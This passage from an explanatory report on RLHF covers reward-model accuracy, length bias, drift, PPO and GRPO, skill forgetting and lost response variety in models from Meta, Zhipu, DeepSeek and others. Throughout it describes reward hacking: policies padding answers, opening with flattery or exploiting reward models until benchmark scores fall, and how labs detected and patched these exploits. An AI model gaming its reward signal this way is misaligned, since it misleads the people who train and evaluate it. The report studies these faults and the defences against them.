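| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0 | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | | | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

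The margin brought a gain of at most half a percentage point over all pairs, though the gain reached 1.6 points where annotators had a strong preference. It also pushed the scores into two clusters, one high and one low, and Touvron and colleagues warned that PPO can be sensitive to such a change. A year later, Meta's Llama 3 team removed the margin because its benefit shrank as the amount of data grew.

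A reward model's accuracy is the share of test comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the response people preferred, so random guessing would score 50%. Meta's Llama 2-70B had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, which reached 63.2% and 64.5%. The reward model for Zhipu's ChatGLM reached 65% at 32 billion parameters and 59% at 6 billion. Meta and Zhipu used different test sets, so the small difference between their best results doesn't show which company's reward model was better.

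Meta's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators 80.7% of the time when they thought one response was significantly better, and 54.7% of the time when they could barely choose. People also disagree with each other about such close pairs, so the model's overall accuracy sounds worse than it is. Still, the model contradicts the annotators on about one comparison in three. These mistakes would mostly cancel out over a long training run if they were random, but not if they all pointed in the same direction.

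### Length bias

By 2023, several teams, including Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, had noticed that RLHF makes responses longer. Longer answers can be better, so this was not obviously a fault, and most researchers treated it as a by-product of PPO. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied how much of the improvement from RLHF was just extra length. The team, led from the University of Texas at Austin, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three public preference datasets.

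"A Long Way to Go" grouped responses into 20-token length ranges and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each range. On WebGPT, a set of questions whose answers OpenAI had paid people to compare, PPO raised the average length from 100 tokens to 230, but responses of the same length scored hardly any better than before.

They then replaced the trained reward model with a formula that ignores everything except length:

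$$R(y) = 1 - \left| \frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1 \right|$$

$L$ is a target length. With a target of 156 tokens, a response of 156 tokens gets a reward of 1 and a response of 78 tokens gets 0.5, regardless of content. OpenAI's models, acting as simulated raters, compared each trained policy with the SFT model it had started from. The table gives the share of comparisons each policy won.

| Dataset and origin of the preferences | PPO with a trained reward model | PPO with the length formula | Longest of eight SFT responses | Share of the trained reward model's gain not due to length |
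|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, human raters | 58% | 56% | 48% | 2% |
| Stack Exchange, upvotes | 58% | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| RLCD, generated automatically | 63% | 64% | 52% | 27% |

The formula did about as well as the trained reward model on all three datasets. The simulated raters' own length bias, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledged, may partly explain this result but cannot fully explain it. On WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight SFT responses produced longer text than PPO with the formula did, but won fewer comparisons. The researchers suspected that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetitive padding would take the policy far from the SFT model, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the formula's win rates on those two datasets fell to 53% and 51%.

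The preference data alone did not explain such a strong effect. WebGPT's raters had chosen the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet when the reward model scored several answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length was 0.72, where 1 would mean that scores rose in exact step with length. Singhal and colleagues tracked individual pairs through training and found that the reward model scored the two answers in most pairs about equally. The pairs it learned to rank correctly by a clear margin were largely those in which people had preferred the longer answer. When it ranked a pair wrongly by a clear margin, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. Because length is easier to learn than quality, a slight preference for longer answers in the data became a strong one in the reward model.

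The team thanked four funders with different interests: the US National Science Foundation, Salesforce, Amazon and Open Philanthropy, which has financed much of the research on AI safety.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, studied the same fault at Fudan University in Shanghai. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's public comparisons, used it to score 4,000 responses from an SFT model, and found that longer responses tended to score higher.

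To fix this, the researchers trained two reward models together and fitted their combined output to the human choices. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The other had 560 million and a higher learning rate, and its input text was blurred with random noise so that it could learn little except crude features such as length. Because the small model already accounted for people's preference for long answers, training pushed the main model less strongly to learn it. They then discarded the small model and ran PPO with the main one.

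The effect depended on the starting model. For a model based on Alpaca, a public set of instructions, ordinary PPO raised the average response length from 513 to 689 on the researchers' measure, while PPO with the new reward model raised it only to 586. In human comparisons with ordinary PPO, the new version scored 57%, with ties counting half. For a model built on BLOOMZ, ordinary PPO had lengthened responses by only about 2%, so there was little excess length to correct.

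Hou and colleagues at Zhipu cited both of these studies in 2024 when they described their own precautions against length bias. They blamed the preference data, in which people tend to prefer long, well-structured answers, and balanced it before training. They grouped pairs that had similar differences in length between the two responses. Within each group, they evened out the number of pairs in which the longer response had won and lost.

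Suppose a bucket holds 900 pairs whose responses differ by 100 to 149 tokens, and the longer response won in 600 of them. A reward model that always picks the longer response is right 67% of the time. After 300 of those 600 pairs are removed, the longer response wins in 300 of the remaining 600 pairs, so the model is right only half the time.

The buckets matter because a dataset can be balanced overall and still produce length bias. If much longer responses usually win and slightly longer ones usually lose, the two can cancel out in the total, but the reward model can still learn to favor very long responses. Narrower buckets reduce this problem further, though each contains fewer pairs to balance.

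Singhal and colleagues had tried almost the same method the year before, with mixed results. It worked very well on Stack Exchange, where PPO with the balanced reward model produced responses averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model. These responses beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, the correlation between reward and length barely changed.

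Zhipu's results were mixed as well. The 32-billion-parameter ChatGLM wrote 305.6 tokens on average after SFT, 379.6 after PPO (24.2% more) and 410.9 after DPO (34.5% more). The ChatGLM report gives these increases as 22.9% and 32.6%, which do not match its own token counts. The 6-billion-parameter model's average rose from 255.3 tokens to 427.5 with DPO (67.5%) but fell to 237.4 with PPO (7.0%). Hou and colleagues wrote that all their models' responses had grown longer, so they seem to have overlooked this exception.

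On AlignBench, a Chinese test that GPT-4 grades out of 10, the small model's score rose from 4.58 after SFT to 4.90 after PPO even though its responses became shorter, so length cannot explain all of the improvement. Hou and colleagues checked response lengths because earlier research had found that GPT-4 tends to give long answers higher grades, and they accepted that length might explain some of their gains in creative writing. They did not publish a run without the balancing, so the effect of balancing on the final policies is unknown.

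DPO does not require a reward model, but Hou and colleagues at Zhipu used theirs to pick the pairs for it, so any preference for length that remained after the balancing could pass into the policy that way too.

It is harder to tell whether length bias affected Llama 2. The responses that Meta's annotators compared grew from an average of 159 tokens in the first weekly batch to 259 in the fourteenth. Touvron and colleagues attributed the growth in their examples to a deliberate shift towards longer conversations, but the average number of turns was 4.4 in the first batch and 4.3 in the last. Meta also asked annotators for harder prompts over time, so the longer responses could be due to those prompts or to length bias. A later comparison with ChatGPT is somewhat reassuring, because Llama 2-Chat's win rate with human judges showed no trend with the number of words.

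The problem recurred in 2025 when MiniMax trained M1 with a reward model that writes out an assessment of each answer. The reward model gave higher scores to long answers, and the policy began to lengthen its responses without getting more of them right. MiniMax had tried to prevent this with more varied training data and deliberately misleading examples, but tests on fixed data often failed to predict what would happen during reinforcement learning. It therefore tracked response length throughout training, which a company would do for cost reasons alone, and recalibrated the reward model whenever length rose without better results.

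### Drift, and Meta's second opinion

As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score text unlike any it was trained on. Touvron and colleagues warned that its accuracy can then fall quickly, citing earlier work led by Thomas Scialom, who was also one of Llama 2's lead authors. They gave no figure for the fall, and appear to have planned for drift rather than discovered it during training.

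They addressed this by collecting new comparisons every week. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as more annotators joined and gained practice. The fresh data kept the reward model up to date, but each new comparison became less informative. As both responses improved, annotators marked more and more pairs as negligibly different.

Each weekly batch also included responses from both the new model and the previous one, so Meta could tell from the annotators' choices, without a separate test, whether the latest round of training had made the model worse.

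Meta's team was also worried about Goodhart's law, the saying that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The team used the same reward models to train Llama 2-Chat and to choose between its versions, so a version could have looked better only because it had learned to score well on them. To check, the team also scored the versions with a more general reward model trained on a variety of public datasets. If the main reward model's scores had kept rising while the general model's stalled or fell, that would have been a sign of reward hacking. The team reported no such divergence and suggested that the regular updates might have prevented it.

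Touvron and colleagues were testing for a fault they had predicted, and a commercial team did not need an alignment motive to do that. Their result deserves some caution because Meta had also mixed public datasets into the training of its main reward models, so the two sources of scores were not independent. If two reward models both favour long answers, their scores will agree even as a policy grows wordier. Anthropic ran a comparable check in 2022, with two reward models trained on separate halves of the same data, and found a divergence. That makes Meta's finding no divergence more surprising, though the results are not directly comparable because the two companies trained their policies differently.

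The team also had three annotators rate a set of responses on a seven-point scale, and the average reward rose with their ratings. This confirms that the scores were informative about the quality of ordinary responses. It is weaker evidence about the very highest scores, which a heavily optimised policy ends up producing and where reward hacking does most of its damage.

### InternLM2 and the repair of exploits

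The Shanghai AI Laboratory assumed that the policy would exploit its reward model and organised training around fixing the resulting problems. Its researchers called the method conditional online RLHF, which covers both how they built the reward model and how they kept it reliable.

The conditional part deals with conflicting preferences. A good medical answer, a good poem and good code have little in common, and the most helpful reply to a risky request may also be the most harmful. Meta had used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but each additional model adds to the cost of training. The Shanghai team used a single reward model with a different system prompt for each kind of preference. These prompts were instructions, placed before the conversation, that specified what to look for in a response. During PPO, the team added the appropriate prompt to each response just before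 scoring it, but never included it in the policy's input.

The team also changed the loss so that easy pairs counted for less. If the reward model predicts the human choice with 73% confidence, the usual loss of 0.31 falls to about 0.09, and at 95% it is almost zero. A pair the reward model gets wrong keeps its full loss. This prevents the millions of easy pairs in the dataset from outweighing the difficult ones.

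The online part consisted of three rounds of PPO and repair. In each round:

1. The team trained the policy with PPO against the current reward model. As training went on, the policy moved towards responses with very high scores, where exploits were easiest to see.
2. Researchers looked for patterns that earned high scores without deserving them.
3. For each pattern, they built preference pairs from responses that the policy had written early and late in the same round. An early response without the exploit could serve as the better example and a late response full of it as the worse one.
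4. They added these pairs to the reward model's training data. Between 20 and 100 pairs were enough to largely stop a given exploit.
5. In parallel, professional annotators compared responses from the SFT model and from policies at different stages of PPO. This slower work improved the reward model in general, especially among high-scoring responses.

Human annotation was too slow to keep up with training, so each round used the comparisons that had arrived by the time it began. The annotators' judgments of the newest policy went into a later round.

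The loss may explain how 100 pairs can correct a reward model trained on up to 2.4 million. An exploit is by definition a bad response with a high score, so the reward model starts out badly wrong on these pairs. If the bad response is 3 points ahead, the loss is 3.05, more than 30 times the reduced loss of about 0.09 on a pair that the reward model gets right by one point. A few exploit pairs can therefore change the scores a good deal.

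The method's weakness is that somebody has to recognise the exploit. Anyone who reads ten responses will notice if a policy opens every answer with the same flattering phrase, but an invented reference that looks right may go unnoticed through all three rounds. The Shanghai researchers did not name the exploits they caught, so readers cannot tell how subtle they were. They said that exploits were easy to detect once the policy reached very high scores, but not how they detected them. They were already looking for reward hacking, and cited earlier research on it when they explained the design.

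### Why DeepSeek kept learned rewards away from reasoning

DeepSeek avoided the problem where it could. It first trained R1-Zero to reason by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards that came entirely from rules. These were the verifiable rewards for correct answers and working programs, plus a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right format. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explained in *DeepSeek-R1* that they had seen reward hacking when they used learned reward models in large-scale reinforcement learning. Retraining a reward model to keep up with the policy would also have required a great deal of computation and complicated the training process.

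During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew much longer. This growth differed from the length bias at Zhipu because the rules gave no credit for long answers. Responses grew because longer reasoning led to more correct solutions. However, R1 sometimes reasoned at excessive length about simple questions.

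Rules cannot measure whether a letter is tactful or a story is good, so for such requests DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on preference pairs judged by its V3 model. It used only pairs with a clear winner and kept chosen and rejected responses similar in length across the dataset. The reward model scored only the final answer, so that it would interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it.

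DeepSeek also limited preference-based rewards to the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last stage of reinforcement learning. It had found that using them for more steps could lead to reward hacking. The expanded version of its paper charts an example, in which the reward from the helpfulness model rises during training while the policy's performance on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, falls.

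DeepSeek thus noticed the fault through a falling benchmark score, which is evidence any company would act on. The timing of the decline also makes sense, because the helpfulness reward model had learned only from questions that did not need careful reasoning, so a policy could get worse at programming without losing any reward. A team that checked only the reward or the quality of the writing might have missed the decline.

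Even a small amount of preference reward appeared to help. During the last stage, R1's score on ArenaHard, which uses GPT-4 to judge answers to open-ended requests, rose from 75.6 to 92.3, and its Codeforces rating also rose. The ArenaHard result probably overstates the benefit, because DeepSeek had used the test's judging prompt to produce the preference pairs, so the model had in effect trained for a very similar judge.

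Guo and colleagues wrote that a reward from a model becomes easier to exploit the longer training continues, and that reinforcement learning on tasks without a reliable check remains an open problem. For such tasks, they used supervised examples from human annotators and only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning.

### Written rules and newer tests

Moonshot AI tried to reduce reward hacking through the written criteria that Kimi K2 used to rank its own responses. Some rules targeted tricks for getting a higher ranking, such as opening with praise for the user or explaining why the answer was excellent. Others discouraged disclaimers and hedging. Moonshot acknowledged that, because of how the rules were worded, the system could favour confident answers to questions that have no certain answer.

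Ordinary reward models have a similar weakness. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and one subtly spoiled. For 784 of the pairs, two New York attorneys drafted or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. A language model then rewrote each answer to introduce one fault, such as a made-up authority, a missing step in the argument or the removal of a necessary caveat. The two versions were almost exactly the same length on average, so length bias could not explain the results. The researchers also used 419 general pairs from an earlier test.

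The reward models scored the good answer higher in between 67.5% and 84.1% of held-out test pairs. Each model did poorly on at least one type of fault. The worst result was on caveats, where one 3-billion-parameter model scored the careful answer higher in only 21% of pairs.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's largest released reward model, with 20 billion parameters, scored 79.9% overall. It scored the good answer higher almost every time in tests of one kind of false authority, but only 61% of the time in tests of one type of broken legal argument. Size alone does not fix the problem, since two competing models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did better overall.

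Liu and colleagues also proposed a fix that needs no retraining. A reward model of this kind turns each response into a long list of numbers, $h$, and calculates the score as a weighted sum, $r = w \cdot h$. The researchers took pairs in which a reward model had scored the spoiled answer higher and calculated how $h$ typically differed between the two answers. They then removed the part of $w$ that responded to this difference. On the types of fault they targeted, the share of pairs in which the good answer scored higher rose by an average of 21 percentage points. Most of the eight models kept their general accuracy, although some became less accurate in particular areas, such as mathematics.

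These faults were introduced deliberately, so the test measures how easily a flawed answer can fool a reward model, not how often a policy would find the same exploit in training. Like the Shanghai laboratory's patches, the repair can't remove an exploit without examples of it.

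## Reinforcement learning and rejection sampling: forgetting, instability and lost variety

A reward model only scores responses. Developers must then use those scores to improve the chat model, and their methods for doing this caused faults even when the scores were sound. Models lost skills the previous version had, training runs became unstable, and responses to the same prompt grew more alike. Developers noticed most of these faults by reading outputs or watching training curves.

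### How Meta used rejection sampling and PPO

Up to RLHF-V4, Meta trained Llama 2-Chat with rejection sampling alone. In each round, the latest 70-billion-parameter model answered every prompt several times, and Meta trained models of all sizes on the highest-scoring responses.

Touvron and colleagues tried up to 100 responses per prompt. The best score rose with the number of responses while the median stayed flat, and the gap between them is roughly how much a round of rejection sampling can gain. The gap also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. Responses are near copies of one another when it is too low and stop making sense when it is too high. For an RLHF version of the model, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 responses. RLHF changed the best temperature, so the team had to keep readjusting it.

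After RLHF-V4, Meta ran PPO on the rejection-sampled model. PPO draws only one response per prompt, but it updates the policy after every batch, so each new batch comes from a slightly better model. Rejection sampling collects its whole dataset from a fixed model before training begins. Because Meta repeated this cycle of sampling and training many times, the difference mattered less than it would in a single run.

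PPO also needs to know whether a response did better or worse than expected. A separate network, the value model, predicts the reward, and the advantage $A$ measures how far the result beat or missed that prediction. PPO then tries to increase

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where $\rho$ is the new policy's probability of a token divided by the probability when the policy wrote it. Meta set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If a token has a positive advantage, PPO makes it more likely, but the incentive stops once its probability has risen by 20%. This keeps one lucky response from changing the model too much in a single update.

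Meta combined its two reward models to calculate the reward. It used the safety score for prompts it had marked as risky and for any response with a safety score below 0.15, and the helpfulness score for everything else. On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe ones. The team then put the scores on a common scale and subtracted the KL penalty, with $\beta$ at 0.01 for the two smallest models and 0.005 for the two largest.

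Each PPO step used 512 responses and took about 330 seconds for the 70-billion-parameter model. Meta ran between 200 and 400 steps, or roughly 18 to 37 hours, and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

### GRPO, the cheaper variant

The value model is usually about as large as the policy, so it uses a lot of memory. It is also hard to train. Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, point out that usually only the last token of a response receives a reward, so the value model has to estimate what every earlier token was worth. This is even harder for long reasoning, because the policy may later reverse what it wrote at the start.

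DeepSeek's answer was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which it introduced in early 2024 for a mathematics model and later used for R1. GRPO has no value model. The policy writes a group of responses to the same question, and the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy answers a mathematics question four times and earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If only the first answer is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43$, or about 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.58. The other possible results are:

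| Correct answers out of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.43 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A correct answer to a hard question therefore counts more than a correct answer to an easy one. The policy learns nothing from a question it always gets right or always gets wrong.

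For R1-Zero, DeepSeek sampled 16 answers to each question. *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that, on mathematics problems with a smaller model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at a common default setting but came close after careful tuning. GRPO's main advantage was therefore that it saved memory and tuning, which a company would want for commercial reasons.

### Skills that disappeared

RLHF-V3, the third version of Llama 2-Chat, was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Meta had no benchmark for rhyme, and the team found the fault by reading outputs while its reward scores were rising.

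The way Meta chose its training data probably explains the loss, although the team left the cause open. Each new version started from the base model, and the team fine-tuned RLHF-V3 only on samples from RLHF-V2. If those samples contained few good rhymes, or the reward model did not score them highly, RLHF-V3 had few examples from which to learn rhyming. In response, the team fine-tuned later versions on the best samples from all earlier versions. Touvron and colleagues said this solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but gave no figures.

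They compared the remedy to earlier reinforcement learning research, including DeepMind's work on the video game StarCraft II, in which an agent kept playing against past versions of itself. They linked the fault to studies of "catastrophic forgetting", a neural network's tendency to lose an old skill while learning a new one. Both ideas came from general machine learning and did not depend on research into controlling future AI systems.

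Zhipu's model lost more mundane skills. Asked "who are you?", it called itself ChatGLM after SFT but only "an AI assistant" after RLHF. It also began to make errors in JSON, a strict text format that programs use to exchange data. A person might overlook a missing bracket, but a program that expects JSON will usually reject the whole response. Hou and colleagues called such failures critical for a live service.

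They suggested two causes. The RLHF prompts covered different situations from the SFT data, and the reward model could not detect such small details. A generic self-description is as polite and fluent as a correct one, so the reward model may not have scored it lower. The KL penalty, already in place, had not prevented either fault. It limits the average change in the policy's responses, so a rare but important behaviour can change a lot without raising the penalty much.

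The team's remedy was to keep some imitation in the training. At each step, the policy learned from the reward and also from a small number of human-written examples of the tasks at risk. In a simplified form, the loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} - \beta \sum_{(x,y)} \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ and $y$ are a prompt and its human-written response, and $\beta$ here sets the weight of imitation instead of the KL penalty. If the policy becomes less likely to give the written response, the second term grows and pulls it back. The team reported that this reduced the forgetting, without publishing a measurement. It also works only for skills that somebody has thought to include.

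Ouyang and colleagues reported forgetting in 2022 and mixed in web text to reduce it, though Hou and colleagues later wrote that earlier studies had paid the problem little attention. The Shanghai AI Laboratory openly copied Ouyang's remedy for InternLM2, adding about half as much pretraining text as PPO data. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely changed, from 63.8 before PPO to 63.7 after. Its score on a set of university entrance and professional exams fell from 49.0 to 47.2. The lab did not publish a run without the extra text, so the text's effect is unclear.

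### Ghost Attention

Early RLHF versions of Llama 2-Chat had a different memory problem. If a user told the model to act as Napoleon, it would stop doing so after a few turns. Meta showed this in a sample conversation, and anyone who chatted with the model for a few minutes could have noticed it. Meta did not say whether the SFT model was any better, so preference fine-tuning may not have been the cause.

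The fix was a method for making training data, which Meta called Ghost Attention:

1. The team took an existing conversation and added an instruction, such as "Act as Napoleon", to every user message.
2. The latest RLHF model wrote responses to these messages. It followed the instruction because it had just read it.
3. The team deleted the instruction from every user message except the first.
4. It fine-tuned the model on the result, counting only the last response towards the loss.

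The model thus learned to respond as if the user had repeated the instruction each time. The fourth step was needed to keep the model from imitating earlier assistant messages, which did not necessarily follow the instruction.

The instructions concerned hobbies, languages and public figures, alone or in combination. The team had Llama 2-Chat supply the lists of hobbies and figures, so that they would not train it to play someone it knew nothing about. Half the time, they also shortened the instruction, for example to "Figure: Napoleon".

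Meta applied the method after RLHF-V3. The model then followed such instructions for more than 20 turns, up to the maximum conversation length it could process. It also obeyed an instruction that was not in the training data, to always answer in haiku. Touvron and colleagues said the method was inspired by context distillation, which Anthropic had used to train a model to behave as if it had read instructions that were no longer there. The idea for the fix therefore came from a safety-motivated lab, although any user could have pointed out the fault.

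### Merging the old model back in

The loss of general ability during preference fine-tuning is often called the "alignment tax". The Qwen team at Alibaba tried to reduce it by directly changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2024) first averaged a model's weights from before and after preference fine-tuning. The merged model recovered some abilities but usually lost part of the gain in preference scores.

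They then merged a little at every training step. Let $\tau$ be the difference between the weights of the SFT model and those of the raw text predictor, so that $\tau$ records what SFT changed. If the usual training update at a given step is $\Delta$, the new update is

$$(1-\alpha)\,F(\Delta) + \alpha\,F(\tau)$$

where $F$ randomly sets most of the entries to zero. Each step thus follows the preferences while also pushing the weights slightly further in the direction of SFT. The weight $\alpha$ has to be tiny because the push accumulates over the whole run. In one set of trials, general benchmark scores were highest with $\alpha$ at 0.0000005. Training remained stable even when $F$ threw away 99.95% of the entries.

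The team tested three models on UltraFeedback, the dataset of GPT-4's judgements. Most of the tests used DPO, and none used PPO.

| Model | Benchmark average before | After ordinary DPO | After DPO with merging | MT-Bench after ordinary DPO | MT-Bench with merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5, 1.8 billion parameters | 41.8 | 41.8 | 42.3 | 4.59 | 4.83 |
| Qwen1.5, 7 billion parameters | 57.3 | 58.4 | 59.5 | 7.18 | 7.30 |
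| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 57.7 | 58.0 | 59.3 | 8.04 | 8.23 |

Merging improved both scores for all three models. However, ordinary DPO had not lowered the average for any of them, so there was no overall tax to remove on this measure. DPO had lowered scores only in particular categories. The smallest model fell from 70.8 to 67.5 on agent tasks, and merging lowered that score further, to 65.8. The method also takes more memory, because it has to store $\tau$ throughout training.

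Runs with almost no KL penalty gave a stronger result. The 7-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench score fell to 6.25 with ordinary training but stayed above 6.9 with merging. Lu and colleagues studied the problem because earlier papers had reported it, and they measured it with standard benchmarks.

### Keeping PPO stable

PPO had a reputation for being unstable, and several Chinese teams published ways to make it more stable. Hou and colleagues at Zhipu found that their reward model gave very different scores to responses on different kinds of task. A routine story might score higher than an excellent proof, so a high score did not mean that a response was good for its prompt.

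They dealt with this by writing a reference response to each prompt before PPO began, using the model itself, and subtracting its score:

$$r = r(y) - r(y_{\text{ref}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Suppose a story scores 3.0 and its reference response 3.5, while a proof scores 1.0 and its reference 0.2. The story has the higher raw score, but subtracting the reference scores gives the story −0.5 and the proof +0.8, before the KL penalty, so PPO discourages the story and encourages the proof. The subtraction uses the reward model as it was trained, to compare two responses to the same prompt. GRPO also compares responses to the same prompt, but uses a group of responses instead of one reference.

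In Zhipu's training curves, rewards now started near zero, which made the early stage smoother. Rewards rose in much the same way with and without the subtraction, so it improved stability more than the final score. The team also removed prompts for which the model's responses all received nearly the same reward, since the policy could learn little from them.

In PPO training for InternLM2, the Shanghai AI Laboratory froze the policy for the first 50 steps and trained only the value model. A value model that has not yet learned to predict rewards gives PPO misleading advantages, which can damage the policy before the predictions improve. The lab also compared starting the value model as a copy of the reward model with starting it as a copy of the SFT model. The reward model copy made larger errors at first but smaller ones after about 20 steps, and the policy trained with it went on to earn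 higher rewards.

The Shanghai lab and DeepSeek both found that PPO worked better when it relied less on the value model's running predictions and more on a response's final reward. A setting called $\lambda$ controls this balance, and at 1 PPO uses the final reward in full. The Shanghai lab chose 0.99, and DeepSeek had to raise $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1 before PPO could compete with GRPO.

The most systematic early study was *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models*, published in July 2023 by Rui Zheng and colleagues at Fudan University. They tested the components of PPO on 7-billion-parameter models and found that the reward could keep climbing while the responses got worse. Response length, KL divergence from the SFT model and perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is, were better warning signs of a collapse than the reward. Limiting how far the policy could move mattered most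 for stability, and the team combined the techniques that worked into a version called PPO-max. They said they wanted to make alignment research and the safe use of language models easier, so the study is hard to classify as commercially motivated.

GRPO still needed careful tuning. DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that setting the clipping limit too low discarded the training signal from many tokens, while setting it too high could make training unstable. In R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set this limit, $\varepsilon$, to 10, which was 50 times Meta's value for PPO. In the second stage, it lowered the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.7 because higher temperatures produced incoherent text.

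### Responses that grew more alike

While adjusting the temperature for rejection sampling, Touvron and colleagues at Meta noticed that RLHF had changed how temperature affected the model's responses. To investigate, they wrote 10 creative prompts, such as a request for a poem, and 10 factual ones, such as a question about a capital city. For each model, they drew 25 responses to each prompt at each of 15 temperatures between 0.1 and 1.5, then measured how many word sequences the responses to each prompt shared.

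For creative prompts, a higher temperature still produced more variety after RLHF, much as it had after SFT. For factual prompts, the later versions gave increasingly similar responses even at high temperatures. Meta presented this as an intriguing discovery. It is mostly desirable for factual questions, since asking for the capital of France twice should produce the same answer. However, the measure compares wording, so it could rate 25 poems as varied even if they all expressed the same idea.

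*Creativity Has Left the Chat* (Mohammadi, 2024) found a much greater loss of variety. Behnam Mohammadi, of Carnegie Mellon University's business school, was interested in using language models to invent customers for market research, but found that chat models kept inventing similar people. He compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with its base model, which had only learned to predict text. Each model wrote 100 customer profiles, each with a review of an imaginary coffee machine.

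| | Base model | Llama 2-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalities | A wide range | Three |
| Personality types, out of 16 | 16 | 6 |
| Ages | Under 10 to nearly 70 | 28 to 35 |
| Gender | About 80% men | Almost all women |
| Average length of review | 109 characters | 457 characters |
| Tone of reviews | From negative to very positive | Almost all very positive |

Mohammadi ran two further tests with simpler prompts. Each model wrote 200 continuations of "Grace Hopper was", a prompt about the American computing pioneer. The average similarity between continuations was 0.35 for Llama 2-Chat and 0.16 for the base model, on a scale where 1 means the same mix of words. Llama 2-Chat's continuations fell into four distinct groups. When Mohammadi changed the opening to steer the model away from its usual descriptions, it soon returned to one of them.

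The last test measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the five most likely next tokens. Scores could range from 0 bits, if the model was certain of one token, to 2.32 bits, if all five were equally likely. The base model averaged 1.48 bits and Llama 2-Chat averaged 0.96.

Mohammadi blamed RLHF, but his comparison cannot separate its effect from that of SFT, since Llama 2-Chat had been through both. This may also be why his results differ so much from Meta's. Meta compared its RLHF versions with the SFT model, so it would not have detected any loss of variety that SFT had already caused. Meta had also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the 70-billion-parameter model's best-scoring responses, which were probably less varied than the full set they were selected from.

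There is still a good theoretical reason to expect RLHF to reduce variety. Under Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 formula, with $\beta$ at 0.01, a response that scores one point higher than an equally likely alternative should become $e^{100}$ (about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$) times as likely. Real training moves in that direction but stops far short of such a ratio.

Mohammadi found the fault through a commercial use that needs variety. Meta had the evidence a year earlier but treated most of it as a curiosity, perhaps because a person who sees one response at a time cannot tell that everyone else is getting nearly the same one.

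### Language mixing, repetition and forgetting in reasoning models

When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with rule-based rewards, the model began to switch between English and Chinese while reasoning. Zhipu's annotators had marked down responses that mixed languages, but R1-Zero's rules checked only the answer and the format. DeepSeek's researchers thought the mixing came from the base model, which had learned mostly from text in those two languages.

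For R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of reasoning that were in the question's language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward kept the language consistent throughout training, whereas language mixing got steadily worse without it. Mathematics scores stayed about the same, but programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people found the result easier to read.

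*DeepSeek-R1* describes the motive for cleaning up the model's reasoning as "primarily product-driven". Alignment researchers also want readable reasoning because it can help people check what a model is doing, but DeepSeek did not need that reason to find or fix the fault. The fix was incomplete, since R1 could still reason and respond in English when a user wrote in a language other than English or Chinese.

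Repetition became more noticeable as responses grew longer. DeepSeek found that R1 repeated itself more when it always chose the most likely next token (greedy decoding), so it tested the model at a temperature of 0.6 and averaged the results of several attempts. Alibaba warned that greedy decoding could make Qwen3 repeat itself endlessly. It suggested penalizing tokens the model had already used, but cautioned that a high penalty could occasionally make the model mix languages.

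While MiniMax was training M1, very long, repetitive responses threatened to destabilise the run. MiniMax therefore stopped a response once 3,000 tokens in a row each had a probability above 99%, reasoning that the model was probably stuck in a loop. Ai2 instead filtered the data for Olmo 3, removing examples of reasoning that were very repetitive or contained many Chinese characters.

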